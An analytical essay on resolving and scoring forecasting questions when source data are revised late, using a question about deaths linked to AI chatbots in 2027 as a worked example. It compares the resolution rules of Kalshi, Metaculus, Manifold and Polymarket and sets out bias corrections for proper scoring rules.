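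The total change of 26,000 was smaller than usual. Figures for 2025 moved up or down by an average of 53,000 between the first and third releases, according to Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026). The first estimate for November 2026 was a loss of 6,000 jobs, but it is entirely possible, according to the same post, that later releases will show a gain.

Even the third release is not final. The monthly survey covers almost 120,000 businesses and government bodies, but it misses new firms and those that closed without replying. Once a year the bureau corrects it using unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly every worker. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026) lists the recent corrections: 598,000 fewer jobs for the year to March 2024, 898,000 fewer for the next year, and a preliminary 79,000 fewer for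 the year to March 2026.

The bureau spreads each correction fairly evenly over the twelve months, as *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* (Berger, 2026) explains. September 2026 belongs to the year that ends in March 2027, so its correction should arrive in early 2028. A correction as small as the latest one would take about 6,600 jobs off each month's job growth, turning September's gain of 3,000 into a loss.

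### Six rules compared

| Rule | When the answer comes | Fidelity to the truth | Cost | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | Immediately | Poor if revisions are large | Very low | Little, if the release is easy to identify |
| Later fixed vintage | After a set wait | Better, if most revisions have arrived by then | Low, but someone must keep the vintage | Little, unless the source closes or changes its method |
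| Latest available data | Whenever the administrator looks | As good as that day's data | Low each time, but the answer is never final | Which day to look |
| A probability | At any time | Reflects the remaining uncertainty | High, because it needs a model | The model's assumptions |
| Annulment | At any time | None | Forecasters get no score for their work | Whether the facts are too unclear to decide |
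| Provisional resolution with a final date | Twice | Poor at first, then as good as a later vintage | Two readings and a second round of scoring | Which later changes count |

Resolving to a probability seems the most honest choice when an early count is close to a threshold, but the probability is hard to choose. If the administrator puts the chance of an eventual Yes at 30%, a contract that would have paid $1 for Yes pays 30 cents. Suppose a list of chatbot deaths stands at 38 on 1 January 2028 and the question is whether it will eventually reach 50. If the list already includes 80% of the deaths it will eventually show, a simple nowcast puts the chance of reaching 50 at roughly 30%. If it includes 70%, the chance is roughly 85%. Nobody could be sure in January 2028 which completeness figure was right, and traders with money on the outcome would argue about it.

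Annulling a question avoids resolving it incorrectly, but it makes a forecasting record less informative, because the cancelled questions will tend to be those with late or disputed evidence. A forecaster could then build an excellent record on AI harms almost entirely from harms that were easy to count.

### Why exchanges and economists choose different releases

Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events, uses the first release. Its *U3* rules cover contracts that pay $1 if the US unemployment rate for a given month is above a stated level. Trading stops at 8:29 a.m. on release day, one minute before the figure comes out. Kalshi normally reads the figure at 10:00 a.m. and pays by the following day, and it ignores any later revision.

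The unemployment rate for November 2026 came out at 4.0%, so a contract on "above 4.0%" would have paid the people who bet on No. On 8 January 2027, the bureau is due to revise its seasonally adjusted unemployment figures for the past five years. Even if November's rate is revised to 4.1%, the people who bet on No would keep their winnings.

The contract also guarantees an answer when data are missing. If no figure appears within three months of the scheduled release, or the bureau announces that none will, Kalshi uses the last available month. The bureau collected no household data for October 2025 because of a government shutdown, so under these rules a contract on that month would have paid out on a different month's rate, which is not what traders thought they were betting on.

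Even a first-release rule can be ambiguous. Kalshi's *ECONSTAT*, a general template for contracts on economic statistics, uses the "first non-preliminary release" unless a contract states otherwise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics labels its first two job estimates for each month as preliminary. Read literally, the template would resolve a question about September's jobs using the third release, which many traders would not expect.

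Economists who evaluate forecasts have less need for speed. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) compared models that forecast US economic growth and inflation between 1985 and mid-2011. They scored the forecasts against the second available estimate of each figure, as earlier economists had done. Real forecasters work in similar conditions, since they build their models on early and noisy data. Lerch and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that a major revision of the statistics can introduce a break into the series.

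Fair (2018), in *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts*, recommends using the latest revised data rather than first or second estimates, because the latest data are the best estimates of what the economy did. But the latest data have been through more revision for some periods than for others. Fair used figures as they stood on 26 January 2018, less than four weeks after the last quarter of 2017 ended. Statisticians had by then been revising the figures for the 1980s for decades.

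Fair notes that the choice of data generally makes only a small difference to the results. That is plausible when a study averages errors over dozens of quarters, but a single yes-or-no question has no other quarters to average over. The answer to the question about September's jobs changed twice in two months.

### When platforms change an answer

Metaculus may resolve a question again if it finds that the first resolution was wrong given the information available at the time. This rule would not cover most late reports. A No resolution in January 2028 would be correct on the information available then, even if the list of chatbot deaths passed 50 that autumn. The question's text must allow later results to change the answer, and even then Metaculus decides whether a new resolution is appropriate.

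Metaculus may also replace a source it considers defunct, obsolete or inadequate with an equivalent. A question's author can prevent this by writing that the question tracks one source's publications regardless of any others. For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to choose the answer that best fits the criteria.

Manifold, a platform where users create and resolve their own markets, mainly with play money, gives its moderators more discretion. Under Manifold's guidance, they may correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but should leave a poor decision alone if the creator can defend it. If a creator resolves a market too early but the answer is very likely to prove right, moderators should ask the creator to reopen it but not insist. They can still change the answer later if it proves wrong. An early resolution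 is therefore provisional in practice, with no date on which it becomes final.

On Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, a user proposes an outcome and others can dispute it. Holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the disputes. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of how these voters have interpreted the rules, describes a general preference for final data over preliminary data when a market's wording doesn't specify which to use. But a proposal that met the criteria when a user made it remains valid even if contradictory evidence appears later. If nobody has made a proposal before the new evidence appears, voters must also consider that evidence.

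The answer can depend on when somebody proposes it. Suppose a Polymarket question asks whether a list of deaths will show at least 50, and its rules don't mention final data. The list shows 52 on 1 January, and in February the compilers remove three duplicates, leaving 49. A user who proposed Yes in January would be right, and so would one who waited until March and proposed No.

The archive also describes inconsistent decisions. Voters insisted on official confirmation for an IndyCar race but accepted news reports for New York's Democratic mayoral primary, even though the rules for both allowed them to rely on a consensus of credible news reports.

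Polymarket handled late evidence better in a market on whether an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or above would happen before August 2025. The earthquake had to occur before the deadline, but the US Geological Survey had until 7 August to list it. After it listed one, the market stayed open another 24 hours in case seismologists revised the magnitude. A question about deaths also needs separate periods for the harm to happen, for it to be recorded, and for the record to be corrected, but the last two have to be months or years long.

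### Fixed wording or later judgement

No set of rules can anticipate every change in a source over two or three years. David Manheim argues in *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* that question writers rely too much on detailed rules and should also agree on the principles behind them. Manheim compares the choice to accounting, where American standards try to cover each case with a rule and international ones rely more on general principles. Rules suit people who don't trust whoever will make the decision, or who need to predict it, but the rules need constant updating as circumstances change.

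Forecasters usually want clear rules, while the people who read forecasts want an answer to the question the author had in mind. A question with clear rules can fail to provide that answer. Manheim gives the example of a question about COVID-19 cases in the first half of 2020, where forecasters might instead have been predicting how quickly laboratories produced tests.

One COVID-19 forecasting dashboard included a question about how many cases Johns Hopkins University would have "reported/estimated" by a certain date. As it became clear that limited testing was missing many infections, forecasters had to guess whether reported or estimated cases would count. Manheim considers it unhelpful to settle such a question by which word came first.

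Manheim thinks that, by default, forecasts should be about events rather than what a source publishes. "The best published estimate" may therefore be a better criterion than a named source's number, since a source can close or a better one can appear. He accepts that this criterion could require an arbitrator.

A commenter replied that Manheim's own principles call for well-specified criteria, so most of the work would still be writing rules, and it was unclear what Metaculus would do differently. They also thought that uncertainty about how a question will resolve does more harm than an occasional answer that follows the wording but misses the point of the question. They had become much less comfortable using Polymarket after what they saw as a change to the criteria for its US election market. They argued that judgement works in a small group of like-minded people, but that a larger group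 won't even agree on which wording is clear.

In response, Manheim argued more narrowly that the question author's intent should decide between readings of an ambiguous question but should not override clear wording. Manheim illustrated the trade-off with H.R. 2280, a US bill on buying guns for other people. A question about whether Democrats will pass that bill with 51 votes in the Senate is clear, but it would resolve as No if Congress passed the same measures inside another bill. Asking about "a bill such as H.R. 2280" gets closer to what readers care about, but Manheim conceded that, as platforms currently work, it would be a worse question because it is harder to resolve.

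For harm counts, the commenter is right about the choice of source. A question about "the best published estimate" of pandemic deaths would have left the administrator to choose between WHO and IHME, whose estimates were millions of deaths apart in 2022. Manheim's concern applies more to changes within a named source, such as a change in what its compilers count. A definition written into the question deals with that. Judgement is then needed only for what the question writer failed to foresee, and the writer can say in advance who will decide.

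### A protocol for the chatbot question

The original statement was that at least 50 deaths in 2027 would be linked to AI chatbots. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, a question's title should match its resolution conditions, so a workable version needs a narrower title: "Will public records allege that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths of at least 50 users in 2027?"

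| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Source | One named public list of deaths. If it closes before 31 December 2028, the administrator annuls the question. If it closes later, the last saved copy decides. |
| Counting rule | Each person who died counts once, however many reports or lawsuits mention them. |
| Event window | The person died between 1 January and 31 December 2027, local time. The report can come later. |
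| Causation standard | A court filing, official finding or news report alleges that the person's own conversations with an AI chatbot contributed to their death. A case stops counting if a court, coroner or official investigator finds that they did not. A settlement changes nothing. |
| Provisional date | The administrator applies these rules to the list on 1 July 2028 and marks the answer as provisional. |
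| Final date | The administrator does so again on 31 December 2029. Evidence that emerges after that date has no effect. |
| Archived snapshots | From January 2027, the administrator saves and publishes the whole list, with the details of each case, on the first day of every month and on the final date. |
| Method changes | The definitions above apply even if the compilers change theirs. If the list stops including the necessary details, the last copy that has them decides. |
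| Disputes | Three people named in advance, with no stake in the outcome, decide by majority. They follow clear wording. Where it is unclear, they choose the reading closest to the question's purpose, which is to count users' deaths. |
| Points | Forecasting closes on 31 December 2027. The platform publishes provisional scores in July 2028 and recalculates them after the final date. Only final scores count towards prizes. |
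| Money | Traders buy separate contracts on the July 2028 and December 2029 answers. Each contract pays once. |

The dates are a compromise between resolving the question early and waiting for late reports. By the provisional date, 1 July 2028, even deaths from December 2027 will have had six months to reach the list. In the invented figures for March 2027, 75% of reports had arrived within six months and all of them within 24. Sewell Setzer's mother sued about eight months after his death. With the same delay, a death in December 2027 would reach the list after the provisional date but well before the final one.

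The causation standard is deliberately low. If the question required a coroner's finding, it might have to stay open until late 2032 to include a case as slow as Molly Russell's, and it would never include a case that was settled, as Setzer's was. The drawback of the low standard is that some of the allegations will be false and never disproved. A question writer who cares more about established causes could add a second question with a stricter standard, a lower threshold and a much later final date.

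The clause on method changes can decide the answer. Suppose the list has 46 qualifying deaths on the provisional date, so the administrator enters No. Over the next 18 months, the compilers add five late cases and remove two. They also widen their definition to include people who followed a chatbot's medical advice, which adds eight deaths that don't meet the question's definition. The website now shows 57 deaths, which would change the answer to Yes without the clause. The clause excludes the eight added under the wider definition, leaving 49, so the final answer is still No.

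Somebody has to read every case to catch this. At five minutes each, 50 cases would take more than four hours, and the administrator would have to do it twice. Metaculus generally rejects questions that need more than about 15 minutes of an administrator's time, unless it judges them important enough. Compilers could cut the work considerably by recording the date of death and the type of allegation in separate fields.

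Metaculus would object less to the subject. Its guidelines prohibit questions about whether particular people will die, but allow questions about deaths in aggregate. They also discourage questions that would, if the stakes were high enough, give someone a reason to cause harm, with exceptions for matters of wide public interest.

Traders could also influence the list. If its compilers accept submissions from anyone, as the AI Incident Database does, people who bet on Yes have a reason to search for forgotten cases and submit them before the deadline, and people who bet on No have a reason to challenge existing entries. Some of this effort would make the list more accurate, but it would also make 2027 hard to compare with years on which nobody had bet.

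### Why money is harder to revise than points

When an answer changes, a platform can recalculate everyone's points, but correcting prizes could require winners to return money. Metaculus divides a tournament's prize pool according to forecasters' scores, so a tournament that included the chatbot question would have to withhold some prize money until the end of 2029 or accept that the payments might not match the final scores.

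Almost every payment on an exchange is hard to correct if the answer later changes. The buyers of a Yes contract and its matching No contract together put up $1, apart from fees, and the winner gets the dollar. To correct the result, the exchange must either recover that dollar from someone who may have withdrawn and spent it, or pay a second dollar from its own funds. Kalshi's unemployment contract subjects a member's position to extra scrutiny when it reaches 7 million $1 contracts. Reversing the result for a member at that level could mean recovering up to $7 million.

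An exchange could instead hold back part of the payout until the final date. The table shows the cost per $1 contract under the protocol's 18-month gap, assuming 4% annual interest and a 10% chance that the answer changes.

| Share paid in July 2028 | Interest lost on the money held back | Average amount paid to the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 cents | 10 cents |
| Half | 3 cents | 5 cents |
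| None | 6 cents | 0 cents |

The two costs are not directly comparable, because a wrong payment moves money from one trader to another, while lost interest leaves traders as a group worse off unless the exchange invests the money and passes on the return. Without that return, the delay also distorts prices. Someone certain of the final answer in July 2028 should pay only about 94 cents for a contract worth $1 at the end of 2029, so the price would be below $1 even if nobody doubted the answer.

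Paying half on each date also makes the price hard to interpret. If traders think the provisional answer has a 30% chance of being Yes and the final answer a 50% chance, a contract that pays half on each should cost about 40 cents, and nobody could work out the two probabilities from that price. Separate contracts would cost about 30 cents and 50 cents, ignoring interest, and the gap between them would show how much traders expected late reports to matter. The protocol therefore uses two contracts. No payment has to be reversed, and traders who don't want to wait until the end of 2029 can buy only the earlier contract or sell the later one before it pays. But two markets divide the same traders between them, and the later contract may attract too few to produce a reliable price.

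## Scoring forecasts on provisional outcomes and re-scoring them

The protocol for the chatbot question gives each forecast a provisional score in July 2028 and a final score after December 2029. The ranking of forecasters can change between those dates, and not only by chance. If early records miss some harms, provisional scores systematically favour forecasts that were too low.

### How early data reward the wrong forecast

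Suppose a question asks whether a new medical chatbot will cause a death in 2027, and the true probability is 30%. If it does, investigators have a 60% chance of confirming the death by the provisional date, and they always confirm it by the final date. They never blame the chatbot for a death it didn't cause. The probability of a provisional Yes is therefore 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18.

The expected Brier score of a forecast q is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer used for scoring is Yes. If p is 0.18 for provisional answers, a forecast of 0.18 has an expected score of 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148. The expected score of a 0.30 forecast is (0.30 − 0.18)² = 0.014 higher, which is worse.

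| Answer used for scoring | Probability of Yes | Expected score, forecast of 0.18 | Expected score, forecast of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional | 0.18 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Final | 0.30 | 0.224 | 0.210 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule in both rows, but it rewards honest forecasts only of the outcome that the platform uses for scoring. Until the final outcomes arrive, someone who correctly puts the risk of a death at 30% scores worse on average than someone who reports 18%.

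Asking more questions makes provisional scores more likely to rank the forecasters in the wrong order. With 100 independent questions like this one, the forecaster who always says 0.30 beats the one who always says 0.18 only if more than 24 answers are Yes. The chance of that is about 5% on provisional answers and 89% on final ones.

Final answers have the same problem if some harms never come to light. If investigators never discover 10% of such deaths, the final score rewards a forecast of 0.27.

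### A correction for missed harms

A platform that knows how often early answers are wrong can correct the scores without waiting for the final outcomes. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) adapt a machine learning method for training models on data with some wrong labels.

Let S(p, 1) be the score of a forecast p if the true answer is Yes, and S(p, 0) its score if the true answer is No. The platform chooses one score to give after a provisional Yes and another after a provisional No so that, on average, each forecast gets the score it would have received on the true answer.

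If the chatbot caused no death, the provisional answer is always No. The score after a provisional No must therefore be S(p, 0). If the chatbot did cause a death, the provisional answer is Yes 60% of the time and No 40% of the time, so

0.6 × (score after a provisional Yes) + 0.4 × S(p, 0) = S(p, 1).

Rearranging gives

score after a provisional Yes = [S(p, 1) − 0.4 S(p, 0)] ÷ 0.6.

For a forecast of 0.30, S(p, 1) is 0.49 and S(p, 0) is 0.09, so a provisional Yes scores (0.49 − 0.036) ÷ 0.6 = 0.757. The expected score is then 0.18 × 0.757 + 0.82 × 0.09 = 0.210, the same as on final data.

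| Forecast | Score after a provisional Yes | Score after a provisional No | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1.099 | 0.032 | 0.224 |
| 0.30 | 0.757 | 0.090 | 0.210 |

The correction gives each provisional Yes more weight, so that it represents both the confirmed death and a share of the deaths that investigators haven't confirmed yet.

Liu and Chen's general formula also allows for false positives, such as a death that the record first blames on a chatbot and an inquest later attributes to something else. If a share m of real harms is missing from the early record, and a share f of questions whose true answer is No get a provisional Yes, the scores are

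after a provisional Yes: [(1 − f) S(p, 1) − m S(p, 0)] ÷ (1 − f − m)

after a provisional No: [(1 − m) S(p, 0) − f S(p, 1)] ÷ (1 − f − m).

When f and m add up to 1, a provisional Yes is equally likely whether or not the harm happened, so early answers contain no information about it and the formula divides by zero.

Corrected scores are meaningful only when averaged over many questions. On a single question, they can fall outside the ordinary Brier range of 0 to 1, where 0 is a perfect score. After a provisional Yes, the 0.18 forecast gets 1.099, and a forecast of 0.90 would get −0.52.

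Averages of corrected scores are also noisier than averages of final scores. In this example, the variance of a corrected score is almost twice as high, so a platform would need about twice as many questions for the same precision. Over 100 questions, the honest forecaster would lead about 82% of the time on corrected scores, compared with 89% on final scores and 5% on uncorrected provisional scores.

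### When the assumed error rate is wrong

The correction is only as good as the estimate of how many harms the early record misses. If the platform gets this wrong, the forecast with the best expected score is

0.18 ÷ (1 − assumed share missed).

The true share missed in the table below is always 40%.

| Assumed share missed | Forecast with the best expected score | Expected score of 0.18 | Expected score of 0.30 | Expected score of 0.45 |
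|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.18 | 0.148 | 0.162 | 0.221 |
| 20% | 0.225 | 0.176 | 0.180 | 0.225 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.224 | 0.210 | 0.233 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.320 | 0.270 | 0.248 |

A platform that assumes 20% still ranks the forecast of 0.18 above the honest one. If it assumes 60%, it rewards people who exaggerate the risk.

A platform can use older questions to estimate the share of harms missed by the provisional date. If 20 past harms eventually came to light and investigators had confirmed 12 of them by that date, the estimate is 40%. But a 95% range for the share confirmed runs from about 39% to 81%, so the corrected score could be rewarding any forecast from 0.22 to 0.47. With so few cases, the platform should publish corrected scores for several assumed values of the missed share and treat a ranking as settled only if it is the same for all of them.

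Another source of information is the forecasters themselves. Liu and Chen propose scoring each person against someone else's answer to the same question. Their method estimates how often those answers are wrong from how often pairs and groups of three people agree. The platform needs to know only whether Yes or No is the more common answer overall. On seven sets of human judgements, the resulting scores ranked people much as scores based on the truth did. However, the method assumes that people make mistakes independently. Forecasters of AI harms mostly read the same news stories, so they could all be wrong together and still score well because they agree.

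*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* describes proxy scoring, a related approach that the 2019 paper contrasts with Liu and Chen's. Proxy scoring compares each person's forecast with the average forecast, after moving that average further from 50%. This gives a score before any evidence arrives, but the score is fair only if the adjusted average is unbiased.

A single error rate can also be wrong for particular kinds of harm. Suppose early records catch 90% of deepfake scandals but 30% of deaths linked to chatbots, and a platform applies the average of 60% to both. For harms with a true probability of 0.30, the platform would reward a forecast of 0.45 on deepfakes and 0.15 on chatbot deaths. When a question has a threshold, the error rate also varies within one kind of harm. If the threshold is 50 deaths, an early list will probably pass it if 200 people die, but probably not if 52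 die.

### Adjusting the forecast instead of the score

Platforms can get the same ranking by adjusting the forecasts. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) study forecasts of when an event will happen, when observation may end before it does. They convert each forecast into a prediction of what observers would see, then score that prediction against what the observers saw.

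In the chatbot example, the platform would multiply every forecast by 0.6. The honest forecast of 0.30 becomes 0.18 and should score 0.148 on provisional answers. The forecast of 0.18 becomes 0.108 and should score 0.153. The honest forecaster again has the better score, and all scores stay between 0 and 1.

If all questions have the same error rate and there are no false positives, this method and Liu and Chen's rank forecasters in the same order under the Brier score. The adjusted forecast's score is 0.36 times the corrected score, plus a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. Adjusted forecasts are easier to explain on a leaderboard, but corrected scores estimate the final scores.

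The platform has to set the error rate independently of the forecasts it is scoring. In experiments by Jonkers and colleagues, some scores that calculated their weights from each forecast ranked worse forecasts above the true one.

### Scoring forecasts of a number

A platform might instead ask how many deaths will occur. The early figure is then an estimate, and how the platform measures forecasters' errors determines whether errors in that estimate distort the ranking.

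Economists face this problem with volatility, the variance of an asset's returns, which nobody can observe even afterwards. They often use the square of the day's return as a stand-in, which is right on average but very noisy. In *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, Patton (2007) examined nine common measures of forecast error. With this stand-in, the true variance was the best forecast under only two of them, squared error and a measure called QLIKE. The best forecast was at most half the true variance under absolute error, and at least three times it under squared proportional error.

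For example, suppose 20 people died, and an early estimate has a two-thirds chance of being 10 and a one-third chance of being 40. The estimate is right on average, since (2 × 10 + 40) ÷ 3 = 20.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 10 | 300 |
| 20 deaths | 13.3 | 200 |

The forecast of 10 scores better under absolute error because the median of the estimates minimizes that error. To minimize squared error, a forecaster should give the mean of the estimates, which is the true figure.

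Patton proved which measures keep the ranking right for any unbiased stand-in. For a forecast h and a stand-in x, they must have the form

a(h) + b(x) + c(h) × (x − h),

where c is a decreasing function and a is a function whose slope is c. The only part that involves both the forecast and the stand-in is c(h) × x. Random errors in x therefore average out of any comparison between two forecasts. Squared error has this form, with a(h) = −h², b(x) = x² and c(h) = −2h.

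Early harm counts usually don't meet the condition that the stand-in be unbiased, because a count that misses 40% of deaths is too low on average. Nagata and Oya (2012), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic*, study biased stand-ins because a standard measure of volatility is also biased. For harms, the obvious step is to replace the early count with a nowcast and score forecasts by squared error. This ranks the forecasts correctly on average if the completeness figure is right.

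Patton left yes-or-no stand-ins to future research, but the same idea works for the Brier score. If a provisional Yes counts as 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 and a provisional No as 0, the average is 0.18 × 1.67 = 0.30. Squared error against these values gives the same ranking as the two methods above.

The forecast also has to be of a mean. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends Patton's analysis to other targets and finds that, among those it considers, only means can be scored with measures that work the same way on a noisy stand-in as on the real outcome. Many platforms ask for the median number of deaths, so they can't use such measures.

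*Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) shows that even a suitable measure can rank two forecasts wrongly by chance, when the stand-in for the true value happens to be far from it. Two suitable measures can also give different rankings when neither forecast is perfect. In Patton's test on IBM's share price, one model scored slightly better on squared error, but the other scored clearly better on QLIKE. A platform should therefore choose its measure before it sees any results.

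### When only Yes answers settle early

So far, every question has had a provisional answer on the same date. Many platforms instead resolve a question as soon as the answer is known. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can then resolve Yes at any time before the deadline, but can resolve No only once the deadline arrives.

In a hypothetical example, 100 questions open in January 2026 and another 100 in January 2027, each about whether a different harm will happen within two years. Each harm has a 30% chance of happening, is equally likely to happen in the first or second year, and is reported immediately. By January 2028, 30 of the older questions have resolved Yes and 70 have resolved No. Of the newer questions, 15 have resolved Yes and 85 are still open.

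| Questions included in January 2028 | Yes answers | Share Yes | Score of a 0.30 forecast | Score of a 0.39 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All resolved questions | 45 of 115 | 39% | 0.247 | 0.238 |
| All questions, with open ones counted as No | 45 of 200 | 22.5% | 0.180 | 0.202 |
| Only questions past their deadline | 30 of 100 | 30% | 0.210 | 0.218 |

A forecaster who gave every question a 30% chance was exactly right, but scoring only the resolved questions makes 30% look too low. Counting the open questions as No makes it look too high. In this example, leaving out every question whose deadline is still ahead, including the 15 that have already resolved as Yes, fixes the problem.

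Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, recommends this filter. Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and gave an imaginary forecaster the exact probability of each one. The forecasts still looked too low at every date before the last deadline.

The effect also appears in real data. Lehmann collected all 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus as of August 2024, and 35 of them had not yet reached their deadlines. One of these, which asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, was in the data only because they had already captured it. Including the 35 questions raised the frequency of Yes answers, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus already adjusts for this in its public track record.

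A dataset of AI harms could have a much larger bias, because a bigger share of its questions may still be open. The extreme case is a dataset that contains only harms that happened. Lerch and colleagues simulated this kind of selection by comparing a forecast that was deliberately far too high with the best possible forecast. Over all outcomes, the exaggerated forecast's average squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67), but on roughly the highest 5% of outcomes its error was smaller (1.61 against 2.12).

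When reports arrive late, the filter has to use the date when a No becomes final. The chatbot question counts deaths that occur by the end of 2027, but its answer can change until 31 December 2029. If the list passes 50 in early 2028, a Yes becomes very likely, but a No could not become final for almost two more years. The question should therefore enter final track records only after December 2029, whatever the answer.

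The filter can require a very long wait. Lehmann gives the example of earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008, which cover the next 30 years and so can't be evaluated fairly until 2038. Lehmann prefers to ask for a probability for each year. In the invented example, forecasters who had given 15% for the first year of each question could be scored on all 200 questions in January 2028. The harm had occurred in that first year for 30 of the 200, which is exactly 15%.

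### Weighting by the chance of having resolved

The filter throws away the 15 early Yes answers. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event such as a death to occur, offers a way to keep them. Medical studies often end while some patients are still alive. As *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) explains, researchers usually observe early deaths but miss many late ones. They compensate by giving each observed outcome a weight of

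1 ÷ the probability of having observed it.

In the example with 200 questions, a harm in a question's first year is known by January 2028 whichever group the question is in, so it gets a weight of 1. A harm in the second year or an answer of No is known by then only for the older half of the questions, so it gets a weight of 2.

| Answer | Number known | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
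| Yes, in the first year | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Yes, in the second year | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| No | 70 | 2 | 140 |

The weighted share of Yes answers is 60 ÷ 200 = 30%, and the forecast of 0.30 again scores 0.210.

A more detailed model of the weights can bring the bias back. If the model uses the date each question opened, it gives second-year answers a probability of 1 of being known for the older questions and 0 for the newer ones. Every known answer then gets a weight of 1, which is the same as scoring all resolved questions without correction. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) identified this problem in data on customers of KKBox, a music streaming service. A method that dropped customers whose outcome was unknown, and therefore overestimated how many would leave, got better weighted scores over long periods than a method designed to handle those customers.

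When the cut-off dates are known, Kvamme and Borgan recommend scoring only the cases whose cut-off comes after the date in question, which amounts to Lehmann's filter. Weights are more useful when the delay varies unpredictably, as it does with inquests. But if only 1% of inquests of some type have finished, each finished one counts as 100. Kvamme and Borgan cap the weights to stop one case from dominating the score, which introduces some bias.

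Weighting also fails if the delay depends on the answer. Suppose coroners open 100 inquests into deaths linked to chatbots, and 30 will eventually find that the chatbot contributed. Those 30 take longer, so after a year coroners have finished only 3 of them, compared with 17 of the other 70. Since 20% of all the inquests have finished, each finished one gets a weight of 5. The 3 findings that a chatbot contributed therefore count as 15 out of 100, half the true figure. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) warns that the usual way of estimating the weights is biased in such cases.

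Weighting each type of case separately helps if case type explains the differences in delay. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) describes simulations in which ignoring such differences let a wrong forecast get a better Brier score than the true one. No weights can help when companies settle lawsuits because the evidence against them is strong, since the cases that reach a verdict are then a poor guide to the cases that settle.

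### Re-scoring step by step

Evaluators can use corrections and weights to estimate the final scores before the evidence is complete. Re-scoring replaces those estimates as the evidence arrives and shows how accurate they were.

1. **Freeze the forecasts.** When a question closes, the platform saves each person's last forecast with the time they made it. Later changes of mind don't count, because they may draw on the evidence used for scoring.
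2. **Archive each vintage.** The platform saves the full list of harms on every scoring date, together with the answers that the administrator derived from it.
3. **Score every vintage separately.** The formula and the set of questions stay the same. If the administrator annuls a question in 2029, the platform also recalculates the earlier averages without it. Otherwise the ranking could change only because a hard question had disappeared.
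4. **Report what moved.** The platform publishes the old and new scores side by side, lists the answers that changed, and says whether late reports, corrections or findings about cause changed them.

Saving the vintages matters because sources often overwrite their old figures. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer include the original numbers, so nobody can use those databases to repeat an evaluation from before the change.

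The table shows a re-scoring of 20 invented questions about AI harms in 2027. Each of three forecasters gave the same probability every time. There were 3 Yes answers in July 2028, 6 in January 2029 and 7 in December 2029, and no Yes was reversed. The corrected scores assume that the July record missed 40% of harms.

| Forecast on every question | July 2028 | July 2028, corrected | January 2029 | December 2029 |
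|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.128 | 0.198 | 0.233 | 0.268 |
| 30% | 0.150 | 0.190 | 0.210 | 0.230 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The 15% forecaster fell from first place to last. In July 2028, the corrected scores had already rightly put the 30% forecaster first, but they still placed the 15% forecaster second. The correction was too small because it assumed the July record had missed 40% of the harms, when it had missed 4 of the 7, or 57%. The platform can add these seven cases to the data behind its estimate for the next set of questions.

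A good report would also list the differences that are too small to matter. The 30% forecaster's final lead over the 50% forecaster is 0.02, but the typical error in that difference over 20 questions is about 0.04, so their ranking could easily be luck.

### Do changing scores weaken incentives?

One objection is that people work harder for a score that is quick and permanent. A forecaster who expects to leave the platform before December 2029 has little reason to care about the final score, and even those who stay may care more about the current leaderboard.

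This preference can change the forecasts. If a forecaster cares equally about the provisional and final Brier scores in the medical chatbot example, their best forecast is halfway between 0.18 and 0.30, at 0.24. If they give the provisional score 70% of the weight, it is about 0.22. Readers can't tell from the forecast alone how much it reflects the forecaster's belief about harm and how much it reflects an expectation that investigations will be slow.

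Early Yes answers have the opposite effect. Lehmann notes that when an event can happen at any time, the first good scores go to forecasters who put a high probability on it happening soon. This gives impatient forecasters a reason to exaggerate that probability. Lehmann considers this harder to fix than the selection effect, because no filter can recover what people believed. A platform could refuse to publish any score before the deadline, but forecasters could still boast about an early success.

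Keeping the first score permanently would strengthen the incentive but reward the wrong forecast, since everyone would then do best to forecast 0.18. Permanent scores also don't necessarily reward honest forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule used by Good Judgment Open and several similar sites is not proper, so forecasters there can sometimes improve their expected score by entering a much higher probability than they believe.

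Correcting the provisional scores removes most of the conflict. With the right error rate, a forecast of 0.30 has the best expected score in both July 2028 and December 2029, so impatient and patient forecasters should give the same answer. If the platform assumes that 20% of harms are missing when the true figure is 40%, a forecast of 0.225 has the best expected early score, which is still closer to 0.30 than the 0.18 that would do best without a correction. The final score uses no correction, so a bad estimate of the error rate doesn't affect it. If readers also want to know what the early record will show, the platform can ask for a separate forecast.

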